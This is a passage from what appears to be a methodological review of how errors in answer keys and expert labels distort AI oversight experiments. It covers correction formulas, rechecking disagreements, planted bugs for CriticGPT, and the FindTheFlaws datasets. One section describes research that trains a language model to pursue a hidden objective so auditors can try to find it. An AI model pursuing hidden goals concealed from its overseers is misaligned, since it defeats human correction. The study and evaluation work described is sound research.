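| 15% | 14.0 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 10.0 | 13.3 | 14.4 |

The loss is greatest with two options, because an overseer who gets a wrongly keyed question wrong always matches the key. Someone who guesses every answer at random scores 1/K on average, where K is the number of options, no matter how many errors the key contains.

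A smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from chance. In the four-option example, an experimenter who used different questions for the two conditions would need about 80% more questions to detect the uplift equally reliably.

Medical statisticians described this problem long before anyone ran oversight experiments. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are if researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig similarly warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right when assessing junior ones.

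### The share of the gap to the expert

Experimenters often report the share of the gap between unaided overseers and experts that a method closes. Independent errors in the answer key don't affect this share if the experimenter scores everyone on the same key.

Suppose true accuracy is 60% for unaided overseers, 75% for assisted ones and 100% for experts. Assistance closes 15 points of the 40-point gap between unaided overseers and experts, or 37.5%. Against the four-option key with 15% errors, the three groups score 53%, 65% and 85%. Assistance then closes 12 points of a 32-point gap, which is still 37.5%.

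If the experimenter tests no experts and assumes they would score 100%, the gap appears to be 47 points instead of 32, and assistance seems to close only 25.5% of it.

An expert score taken from elsewhere can cause the same problem, as with the 90% that Bowman and colleagues used for MMLU. If experts' true accuracy were 90% and 6.49% of the key's answers were wrong, experts would match the key about 84% of the time. The participants' 18.2-point uplift would then have closed 67% of the gap to experts instead of 55%. The 6.49% comes from the audit of MMLU and includes faults other than wrong answers in the key, so the true correction is probably smaller.

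### Mistakes that the overseer and the key share

An assisted overseer may share the key's mistakes if the assistant learned from the same textbooks as the question writers, or from the same labels. Even an overseer who doesn't hold the misconception can make the same mistake by trusting the assistant.

Consider yes-or-no questions with a key that is wrong on 15% of them. A careful overseer is right 90% of the time whether or not the key is, and so matches it on 90% of the correctly keyed questions and 10% of the others. A second overseer defers to a model that shares many of the key's mistakes, and matches the key on 85% of the correctly keyed questions and 60% of the others. They score:

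- Careful overseer: 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78.0%
- Deferring overseer: 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 81.3%

The deferring overseer scores about three points higher against the key, although their true accuracy is 78.3%, almost 12 points below the careful overseer's 90%. If the two overseers were the same person with and without assistance, the experimenter would report that the assistance helped.

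The result depends on how many keys are wrong:

| Key error rate | Careful: true | Careful: measured | Deferring: true | Deferring: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| 15% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| 25% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

The order reverses when about 9% of the keys are wrong. The deferring overseer matches the key 5 points less often on correctly keyed questions but 50 points more often on incorrectly keyed ones, so a fairly small share of wrong keys can decide the comparison.

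An experimenter can bound the effect of errors in the key without knowing how many mistakes the overseer and the key share. If a share e of the questions are wrongly keyed, they can add at most e to the measured uplift. Any uplift larger than e must therefore come partly from correctly keyed questions. To be sure that true accuracy rose, the uplift has to be larger than 2e, because the unaided overseer might have been right on every wrongly keyed question and the assisted one wrong on all of them.

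The uplift that Bowman and colleagues measured on MMLU passes this stricter test. Even if the key were wrong on 6.49% of their questions, shared mistakes could account for at most 13 of the 18.2 points. A 10-point uplift measured against a key with 15% errors would not establish a real improvement without further evidence about the mistakes.

### Errors as a ceiling on scores

GPQA's David Rein argues that a benchmark with many mistakes can still be very useful. If experimenters can estimate the share of sound questions, only scores above that share become hard to interpret. Rein applies this to the full GPQA collection, where experts' adjusted agreement rate was 74%. He would read a model's progress up to 74% as improvement in answering hard science questions, but would be more careful about interpreting differences between models that score higher.

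The argument assumes, as Rein states, that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the key on faulty ones. He adds that some faults are predictable, like those in the question about Kraus operators. He expects a model that scores well above the ceiling to be getting better at predicting such faults, which he considers a useful skill in itself.

Predictable mistakes can also mislead when scores are below the ceiling. In the example of the careful and deferring overseers, the ceiling is 85% and both score below it, but they are still ranked in the wrong order. Rein's assumption may hold for a series of models that improve at science generally. It's less safe for comparing overseers, because an overseer who relies on a model can pick up its mistakes along with its knowledge.

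Even when mistakes are independent, the ceiling argument supports only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. The 20-point uplift shrank to 16 points even though the scores were well below the ceiling.

*TamilEOT* (2026) tests whether models can detect when someone speaking Tamil on the telephone has finished their turn. After a listener checked 197 clips, the researchers estimated that 97.1% of the test labels are right. Their best model scores 86.13%, well below that, so label errors can explain only a small part of its shortfall. Label errors could still determine which of two models ranks higher when their scores are one point apart. The 97.1% estimate is uncertain because the listener heard each clip only once, without the audio that followed. Three of the listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

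A score higher than the share of correct labels is a clearer warning, because the model must have matched some of the wrong ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories, and finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. It discusses a model that scored 98.8%, which would have to match about 89% of the wrong labels if the test documents have the same error rate. A model could do this without using the documents' content. Identification codes added during litigation appear on 92% of the documents, and a classifier given only these codes matches 69% of the labels.

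### Knee X-rays scored against two standards

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same assisted and unassisted decisions against two reference standards. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students aged 15 to 18, with no medical training, looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays.

Each student judged all 50 images twice, once with an AI model's help and once without, at least 28 days apart. The researchers randomly assigned which came first. When students had the AI's help, they first recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the model's prediction, its confidence and a heat map of the areas that influenced it. They then gave a final diagnosis, which the researchers could compare with the first.

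The 50 images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public collection whose labels were also used to train the model. According to those labels, half the images showed disease, and the model was right on 35, with eight missed cases and seven false alarms. The researchers chose the images so that students would get both good and bad advice from the model.

A radiologist and two radiology residents produced the second standard. They graded the images without seeing the original labels, the model's predictions, the students' answers or each other's grades. On the Kellgren-Lawrence scale they used, grade 0 means no osteoarthritis, grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 count as disease. They discussed disputed images in a meeting led by another resident.

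The panel judged 23 of the 50 images doubtful. Of the 25 images originally labelled healthy, it judged 14 doubtful and five diseased. Of the 25 originally labelled diseased, it judged nine doubtful and none healthy. The main analysis dropped the doubtful images, which left 21 diseased knees and only six healthy ones.

Students were right 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with the AI when scored against the original labels. On the 27 remaining images, scored against the panel's labels, they were right 78.4% of the time alone and 80.8% with the AI. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer with and without the AI. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

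| Labels used for scoring | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, without doubtful images | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as diseased | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |
| Original, only the images the panel found clear | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Original, only the images the panel found doubtful | 23 | 1.37 | below 0.001 |

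The benefit disappeared in the second row mainly because 23 images were removed. The fifth row makes the experts' corrections to the labels a less likely explanation, since the original labels and the panel's give nearly the same odds ratio on the 27 clear images, and neither ratio is statistically significant. The third and fourth rows test the labels more directly because they keep all 50 images and change only how they are scored. The benefit is smaller in both, and close to zero in one.

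Most of the AI's measured effect was on the doubtful images. After seeing its predictions for those images, students changed 116 answers to match the original label and 26 away from it. On the clear images, they changed 68 answers to match the label and 33 away from it. The model was trained on the collection's labels, so it may have led students to settle borderline cases the way the collection does. Those answers would be marked correct against the original labels whether or not the diagnoses were defensible.

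The AI may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's odds ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the benefit measured against the original labels. Two other tests on the clear images showed a small, statistically significant gain. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on diseased and healthy knees, rose from 76.4% to 81.0%, almost as much as raw accuracy rose under the original labels. But half of that average depends on only six healthy knees, and the AI got all six right.

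The higher raw scores under the panel's standard are also misleading, because labeling all 27 images diseased would have scored 77.8%.

The choice of standard also affected how often students seemed to trust the AI too much. They accepted a wrong prediction in 15.6% of trials when scored against the original labels. The figure fell to 11.4% on the 27 clear images, and to 7.8% when Baltay and colleagues also switched to the panel's labels. The panel had relabeled five images from healthy to diseased. The AI had classified three of them as diseased, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from wrong to right. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions to agree with it changed from right to wrong.

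The rule for doubtful images determined which kind of bad advice students seemed to accept. Every mistaken acceptance involved a missed case when those images were excluded, but 247 of the 354 mistaken acceptances involved false alarms when the images were counted as healthy. The researchers treat this difference as a result of the scoring rule, not as a finding about the students.

The personality results were just as unstable. Under the original labels, more extraverted students were less accurate, and the association remained significant after correction for testing several traits. Under the panel's labels, the association reversed direction and was no longer significant. The researchers draw no conclusion about personality from either result.

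The panel isn't clearly a better standard than the one it replaced. Its members agreed little before discussion, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on whether disease was present. Their grades were also higher on average than the original labels, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for disease. Some images with identical sets of initial ratings received different final grades. The researchers set up the panel after noticing that the original labels often differed from the students' and the AI's judgments, and they had not preregistered the study.

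The study was also small, and 17 of the 68 enrolled students missed the second session. The model was deliberately mediocre, and its training images may have included other X-rays of the same patients. The researchers did not screen for inattention, though the benefit under the original labels grew when they excluded very fast answers. Clinicians might respond to AI advice differently from teenagers.

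The study doesn't demonstrate the shared mistakes in the example of the deferring overseer. The AI matched the original label on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 82% of the other images. The experiment shows that a benefit can depend on which expert standard the researchers use, but it doesn't show that the assistance made students worse.

### Correcting for known error rates

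An experimenter who knows how often a reference standard is wrong can correct for it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the correction for human graders who make mistakes. Let r be the share of answers that the graders mark as correct. Let s be the probability that they accept a right answer, and α the probability that they accept a wrong one. If the true share of right answers is θ, then:

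r = sθ + α(1 − θ), which gives θ = (r − α) ÷ (s − α)

The same formula works for an answer key. A four-option key with 15% errors accepts 85% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so s is 0.85 and α is 0.05. A measured score of 69% becomes (0.69 − 0.05) ÷ 0.80, or 80%, and a score of 53% becomes 60%, which restores the 20-point uplift.

The correction does not strengthen the evidence for that uplift, because dividing by 0.80 increases both the uplift and its random error by a quarter. The random error grows much more when the standard barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a judge on questions that combine text and images. It accepted 84.4% of right answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones. The difference is 44.2 percentage points, so the correction would more than double the random error in its acceptance rate. Mistakes in estimating s and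 α add further uncertainty, which the experimenter can't remove by having the judge grade more answers.

The correction also requires a good estimate of the error rates. If 25% of the keys in the four-option example were wrong, instead of 15%, a measured uplift of 16 points would correspond to a true uplift of 24 points instead of 20. Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam cover about this range. The error rate can't be inferred from a single score, since an overseer with 69% accuracy would score 69% on a perfect key, and so would one with 91% accuracy on a key with 25% errors.

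Error rates measured on one set of questions may not apply to another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in part of a vision benchmark. When the researchers corrected the judges' verdicts with error rates from four other sets of images, the estimates ranged from 42% to 87%, so the result depended more on the choice of error rates than on the verdicts. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48%.

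When nobody has measured the error rates, researchers sometimes use agreement between experts instead. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes a correction based on kappa for medical studies in which both the new test and the reference depend on experts' unreliable readings. But kappa can't be used to detect mistakes that all the experts share.

Shared mistakes cause the most trouble, because the formula assumes that the key is equally likely to be wrong whether the overseer is right or wrong. For yes-or-no questions and a key with 15% errors, s is 0.85 and α is 0.15. The correction raises the careful overseer's score from 78.0% to 90%, which is their true accuracy. It raises the deferring overseer's score from 81.3% to 94.6%, although their true accuracy is 78.3%, and so widens the worse overseer's lead.

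A dataset with several defects is even harder to correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* found that fixing wrong labels raised measured accuracy, while removing duplicates and identification codes lowered it. These effects didn't simply add up, so the researchers had to fix all the defects together and measure accuracy again.

### Estimating the error rates from two imperfect tests

Hui and Walter showed how to estimate two tests' error rates without knowing any right answers. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of a disease. The six unknowns are each test's rates of false alarms and missed cases, and the share of people with the disease in each population. People in each population fall into four groups: positive on both tests, on neither, on only the first, or on only the second. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each population provides three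 independent numbers. Two populations provide six, enough to solve for the six unknowns.

They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people at a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease. It also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

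This is encouraging, but the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second population, and they can't be used to check for false alarms. The example is also not ideal for the method, which assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests, so someone whose skin reacts unusually could get a wrong result on both.

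The error rates must also be the same in both populations. The data provide six numbers to estimate six unknowns, which leaves none to test either assumption. As with the Dawid-Skene model, the researchers must also assume that the tests are better than chance, because a mirror-image solution fits the data equally well.

An experimenter could adapt the method by treating the overseer and the reference standard as the two tests, each judging whether a model's answer is right. The two populations could be a weak model's and a strong model's answers to the same questions, since the strong model would be right more often. But the strong model's wrong answers may be more convincing, in which case the error rates would differ between the two populations. Shared mistakes would again be a worse problem, because if the overseer and the standard always gave the same verdict, the method would estimate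 both error rates as zero.

Adding more tests or a more complicated model doesn't remove the need for assumptions. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting results for a range of models.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

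If an expert rechecks only the questions on which the overseer and the key disagree, every mistake they share stays uncorrected and counts as a success for the overseer. Medical researchers call this seemingly efficient method discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

Suppose the careful and deferring overseers each answer 2,000 questions, of which 300 have wrong keys. For each overseer, an expert who never errs rechecks every question where the overseer disagrees with the key, and corrects the key if it is wrong. The careful overseer disagrees with 270 of the wrong keys, so the expert fixes those and misses 30. The deferring overseer disagrees with only 120, which leaves 180 wrong keys that still count in that overseer's favour.

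| | Careful overseer | Deferring overseer |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Score on the original key | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| Score after rechecking disagreements | 91.5% | 87.3% |

The method now ranks the overseers correctly, but it still overstates the deferring overseer's score by nine points. A true difference of almost 12 points between the overseers appears as about four.

To remove this bias, the expert should also recheck a random sample of the agreements. The deferring overseer agrees with the key on 1,625 questions, and 11% of those are shared mistakes. In a sample of 200, the expert would find about 22. The experimenter could then estimate a total of about 180 shared mistakes and subtract nine points from the score.

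Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, work through the medical version with invented figures. In 3,000 specimens, a new test detects 90% of the cases that an imperfect reference test calls diseased. They then use a perfect test to recheck 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results, and estimate that the new test really detects 95.6% of diseased specimens. With the same figures, rechecking only the disagreements would have given an estimate of 98.6%. Their method needed 800 uses of the perfect test, while comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would have needed 1,450 for the same precision.

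The original score was too low in this case, and rechecking the disagreements made it too high. Hawkins and colleagues show that neither score is always closer to the truth. The original score can be too high or too low, depending on how the reference test's errors are distributed.

The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by rechecking only its disagreements with the key, even when the recheck uses an excellent reference standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of the field, reports that researchers typically advise against the practice. Rechecking disagreements can still show whether the test or the key is right more often when they differ, if the expert who rechecks them is reliable.

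Some researchers recheck disagreements without using the results to change the scores. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers used a third test to recheck 86 results on which a new system and the comparison test differed. The third test matched the new system on 55 of them. The researchers reported this but did not reclassify any result, because the third test could also be wrong and they had not used it to recheck results on which the first two tests agreed.

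The FDA also objects to using the new test's result to decide which cases need further checking, because the resulting standard will tend to favour that test. The equivalent in an oversight experiment is rechecking the answer key only where the AI assistant disagrees with it. The expert will then correct many of the errors in the key that counted against the assistant, but none that counted in its favour. Choosing which questions to recheck at random avoids this bias, though the expert will spend more time on answers that turn out to be right.

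## Tasks with the answer built in

Experimenters can avoid depending on experts' answers by setting up a task so that they know the answer before anyone attempts it. They can withhold information from the overseer, generate a problem from its solution, train a known property into a model, or plant an error in sound work. These methods save expert time, but the built-in answer can still be wrong.

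### Withholding information

In some experiments, the overseer lacks only information that the experimenter has. *FindTheFlaws* reviews debate experiments in which AI models use quotations to argue for different answers to a question about a story, and a judge who can't read the whole story decides between them.

Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around. One model argues that he had heard a distress call, and the other that he feared a mutiny. The experimenter can check the answer in the story, while the judge must decide from the passages that the models choose to quote. Anyone with time to read the story can act as the expert tier.

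Readers can still misunderstand a story. In QuALITY, the collection most of these experiments use, question writers and readers sometimes disagreed about the answers. The judge's disadvantage is also unusual because half an hour with the text would remove it, whereas a person without medical training can't catch up with a doctor by reading the patient's file.

### Generating a problem from its solution

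Someone who multiplies 89 by 97 and asks for the factors of 8,633 knows the answer without solving the problem. A computer program can produce harder problems in a similar way. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write such programs for existing mathematics questions. Each has a template with gaps for names and numbers, a generator that fills the gaps with permitted values, and an answer program that calculates the result. For a question about someone who gives away k of their n apples, the generator picks a k smaller than n, and the answer program returns n − k. For a harder version in which the person then buys m more, it returns n − k + m.

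The model that writes the program doesn't have to solve the resulting problems itself, but a program can run without errors and still compute the answer to a different question from the one the problem states.

When only the numbers and wording change, Cheng and colleagues can test the program by checking that it reproduces the stored answer to the original question. Six auditors with doctorates in science or technical subjects then solved the new questions without seeing the code. They accepted all 220 they checked, of which 209 were new and 11 restated the original. With no errors found in the 209 new questions, the true error rate is below 1.4% with 95% confidence.

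When the calculation itself changes, there is no stored answer to compare with. Cheng and colleagues instead showed an AI judge the program's answer twice and an altered answer three times, and kept the question if at least four of the judge's five verdicts were right. The auditors initially accepted 1,733 of the 2,299 questions that passed this check (75.4%). Some programs mishandled boundary cases, some questions had two possible readings, and some values made the problem trivial. Repairs raised the number of usable questions to 2,187.

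For three collections, Cheng and colleagues also had a judge pick the hardest of up to five candidates for each original question. The auditors initially rejected 35% of these, compared with 28% of candidates not selected for difficulty. A gap this small could be chance, but it would also arise if some questions looked hard only because they were faulty, as probably happened in Humanity's Last Exam.

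Testing a program on the original question is unreliable if the stored answer is wrong, because a correct program will fail and a program with the same mistake will pass. Land and Bikel found a wrong answer in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues also used. In that problem, Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game, and Julie scores 4 fewer, which is 10. In the next game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first, which is 4. Sasha's total is 14 + 4 = 18, but the stored answer is 14.

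No experts audited the new GSM8K questions. The share that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got wrong fell from 2.12% before the rewriting to 0.76% after it, which is indirect evidence that the new questions are sound. Rewriting therefore seems to have removed more faults than it carried over.

### Training a known property into a model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people can find out what a model is trying to do. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Because the researchers had chosen the objective, they could tell whether a team had found it. An expert could not have supplied the answer for an ordinary model, since nobody can reliably read a model's objectives.

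The training may not have the intended effect, however. A model trained to flatter people may do so only in situations that resemble its training, so researchers have to check that the intended property appears in new situations before they score teams on finding it. The model may also pick up unintended properties, and a team that correctly reports one would get no credit if the researchers accept only the planned answer.

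### Planting bugs in computer code

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain that they didn't rely only on critiques of unedited code because much of it contains no serious bug. Reviewers may also struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, or to notice a problem that every critique has missed. With a planted bug, the reviewer knows at least one problem that a good critique should mention.

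McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work. They also ran an AI critic on the edited code three times, and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but found that the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to spot.

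To score the critiques, contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They had the description of the bug in front of them, and rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points:

- whether it caught the planted bug
- whether it covered all the clear and severe problems
- whether it invented problems or complained about trivial ones
- how helpful it was overall

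McAleese and colleagues then calculated how often critiques from one source scored higher than those from another. They used these comparisons because contractors rated more consistently within a set of four than across sets. Nobody rated their own critique in the evaluation, but contractors did rate their own work while producing the training data, and usually rated it higher than independent raters did.

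Planting bugs made the scoring more reliable. According to AIwire (2024), contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught the specified bug than on whether it was comprehensive or full of trivial complaints.

Contractors also wrote their own critiques for comparison. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular software libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely outperform the models.

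CriticGPT's advantage looks smaller on naturally occurring bugs, which came from ChatGPT code that an earlier reviewer had marked down for a clear fault. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. The 63% figure is uncertain because OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also gives it for a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

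If the figure does refer to human critiques, several things could explain the drop. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs, all of which a person had already found. Most of CriticGPT's training data also contained planted bugs. Neither set includes natural bugs that every reviewer missed, which a method for overseeing more capable models would also have to catch.

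The rule for choosing planted bugs also affects comparisons between models, because bugs selected for being sometimes missed by one critic are harder for that critic than for others. Contractors sometimes used ChatGPT as the critic and sometimes an early version of CriticGPT, so it isn't clear which of the two was at a greater disadvantage.

A planted bug is usually in one place, where a critic can point to it. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and that its study did not cover such mistakes.

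### Flawed solutions in other fields

*FindTheFlaws* extends the approach to long solutions in mathematics, science, medicine, law, Lojban and coding. Some of the flaws in these solutions were planted, and others are mistakes a model made without being told to.

| Collection | Where the flaws came from | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | GPT-4 altered a step in an expert's solution | The researchers reviewed and corrected the altered solutions |
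| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution | Specialists edited or rewrote 165 drafts and accepted 33 unchanged |
| Python650 | GPT-4 put a bug into a working program | Tests confirmed the bug, then two programmers judged each program |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4 made its own mistakes on medical exam questions | Two clinicians answered each question and criticised GPT-4's reasoning |
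| CELS | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to questions in law, surgery and Lojban | Two or three specialists checked every sentence |

The instructions to the specialists who worked on GPQA Diamond Plus required an error subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. The error also needed a clear starting point, so that another expert would pick the same step as the first wrong one.

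The medical questions show how experts' expectations can affect their verdicts. The researchers chose questions so that GPT-4's answer disagreed with the key 80% of the time. Partway through, they began telling the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of questions before the warning and 57.6% after it. The clinicians who gave the second opinions showed no significant change. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance what to tell annotators about how many items are flawed, and tell them all the same thing.

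Choosing questions that a model seems to get wrong also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. *FindTheFlaws* marks these questions as unreliable and leaves them out of its results.

Models had to say whether each solution was sound or flawed and identify the error in the flawed ones. The table gives the best model's results from *FindTheFlaws* as published at the AAAI conference in 2026. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The verdict results are F1 scores for recognising sound solutions. For Python650, the models judged arguments about the programs, and for CELS they judged single sentences.

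| Collection | Verdict, best model (F1) | Error identified, best model | Error identified, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | 87% | not tested |
| Python650 | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| CELS Law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

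Scores for verdicts and for identifying errors use different scales, so they can't be subtracted from each other. Comparing models on each score is more informative. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the errors. With verdicts alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good as critics.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

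Most oversight experiments record only whether the overseer correctly accepted or rejected a solution. *FindTheFlaws* argues that this isn't enough, because an overseer who rejects a flawed solution without finding the real error may be relying on a habit that fails on harder problems.

Suppose a driver covers 120 km at 40 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and the question asks for the average speed. The experimenter plants an error in the last step of this solution:

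1. The outward trip takes 120 ÷ 40 = 3 hours.
2. The return trip takes 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours.
3. The driver covers 240 km in 5 hours.
4. The average speed is 240 ÷ 5 = 46 km/h.

The last line should say 48. An overseer rejects the solution because it doesn't average the two speeds, 40 and 60, to get 50. The verdict matches the reference standard, but the overseer is objecting to a correct method and would also have rejected the sound solution.

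Including sound solutions in the experiment exposes this overseer but doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose an overseer judges 50 flawed and 50 sound solutions. Alone, they accept 45 of the sound ones and reject 30 of the flawed ones, always for the real error. With an assistant, they still accept 45 sound ones and now reject 40 flawed ones, but 15 of those rejections are for errors that aren't there. Accuracy rises from 75% to 85% if every correct verdict counts, but falls from 75% to 70% if a rejection counts only when the overseer found the real error.

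Older models, at least, often give bad reasons for correct verdicts. For each program in Python650, GPT-4 wrote one argument that the program worked and one that it didn't. Programmers found problems with the argument for the correct verdict in 323 of 648 cases.

Reasons are harder to score than verdicts because experts agree less about errors than about verdicts. When asked to find the errors in arguments that reached the right verdict about a program, human experts matched the recorded error only 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time. Even when o3 could compare the flawed GPQA solutions with the sound ones, it identified the recorded first error in only 79% of cases. An overseer may also find a real error that nobody recorded and get no credit for it. Experimenters who score reasons should therefore also report the verdict score and have someone read the cases where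 the two scores differ.

### When the built-in answer is wrong

An experimenter can be mistaken about an error they planted. They know that they changed something, but they may be wrong to assume that the original was sound or that the change made it worse.

Originals that people have checked can still contain mistakes. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless", and it found hundreds of errors. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that 24% of this data had errors and that human reviewers later confirmed them. *FindTheFlaws* started with 187 expert-written TheoremQA solutions and kept 95, partly because some of the originals contained mistakes.

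If 10% of the solutions labeled sound contain an unnoticed error, an overseer who never makes a mistake will reject those solutions and be marked wrong each time. In an experiment where half the solutions are labeled sound and half flawed, this overseer would score 95%.

Some planted errors also fail to make the final answer wrong. In four TheoremQA questions, the altered solution contained a significant calculation error but still happened to reach the right answer. An overseer who checks only the final answer would accept these solutions, and the reference standard would count that as a failure.

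Computer-generated answers can also be disputed. For the Lojban questions, a program generated random sentences, and an automatic parser confirmed that they were grammatical. The researchers paired each sentence with a scrambled version and asked which was grammatical. A reviewer with four years' experience of the language objected to 18 of the 48 questions, arguing that neither sentence was correct. A more experienced reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the relevant rule, and that the stored answers were still clearly better than the alternatives.

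Land and Bikel's audit suggests that such problems are widespread. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, to find suspect answers in seven collections. Their model describes how likely an AI model of ability θ is to match the key on a given question:

P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the result depends on ability. The probability for very weak models is c, often close to chance, and the probability for very strong ones is d. On a sound question, even a hard one, d should be close to 1, but it should be close to 0 if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and at 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better.

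They applied this to 19,164 questions and flagged 874. GPT-5.4 then read other models' arguments for both answers and decided whether the key was right. It rated 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding subjective ones, it judged the key wrong 95% of the time. These figures depend on GPT-5.4, another strong model, which may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers were used to flag the questions.

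Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious questions themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that the most common source of bad labels was the way researchers had constructed or checked the questions, which includes planted errors, automatic format checks and older AI judges. The other main sources were errors copied from earlier collections and questions with no single best answer.

Many of the examples come from RM-Bench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two answers. For its general chat questions, GPT-4o wrote an answer, and the researchers inserted factual errors to create a worse version. They also produced short and detailed forms of both. In one question about cooking snails, the answer marked as better sums up the recipe in a single sentence, while the one marked as worse gives ingredients, measurements, oven temperature and cooking time. Every generative model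 in the audit that answered this question disagreed with the key. Another question asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, but the answer marked as better uses a different language, and only the version with planted errors uses the one requested.

Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the chat questions that paired a short, sound answer with a detailed, flawed one. They flagged 13% when both answers were detailed, and 15% when only the sound answer was detailed. But the unequal pairs were included in RM-Bench to test whether models prefer style to accuracy, so strong models that choose the longer answer may be showing the bias the test was designed to detect. The statistics can't distinguish this bias from a bad label, so someone has to read the answers and decide whether the planted error matters more than the missing detail.

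Bad labels can also favour particular judges. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score answers by how much people would like them, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged preference questions, while similar models agreed on 38%. Skywork-Reward V2 may have seen these questions or related data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. Either way, an experimenter who trusted the key would overrate it as a judge.

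Experts who don't know which version contains the planted error can catch many of these problems before the experiment begins. *FindTheFlaws* had two programmers judge each program in Python650 before they saw any arguments about it. A university lecturer in computer science decided the 32 cases where the programmers disagreed with each other or with the built-in label. The researchers removed two problems from the dataset because the programs' output depended on the Python version.

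## Tests and reference implementations as the standard for code

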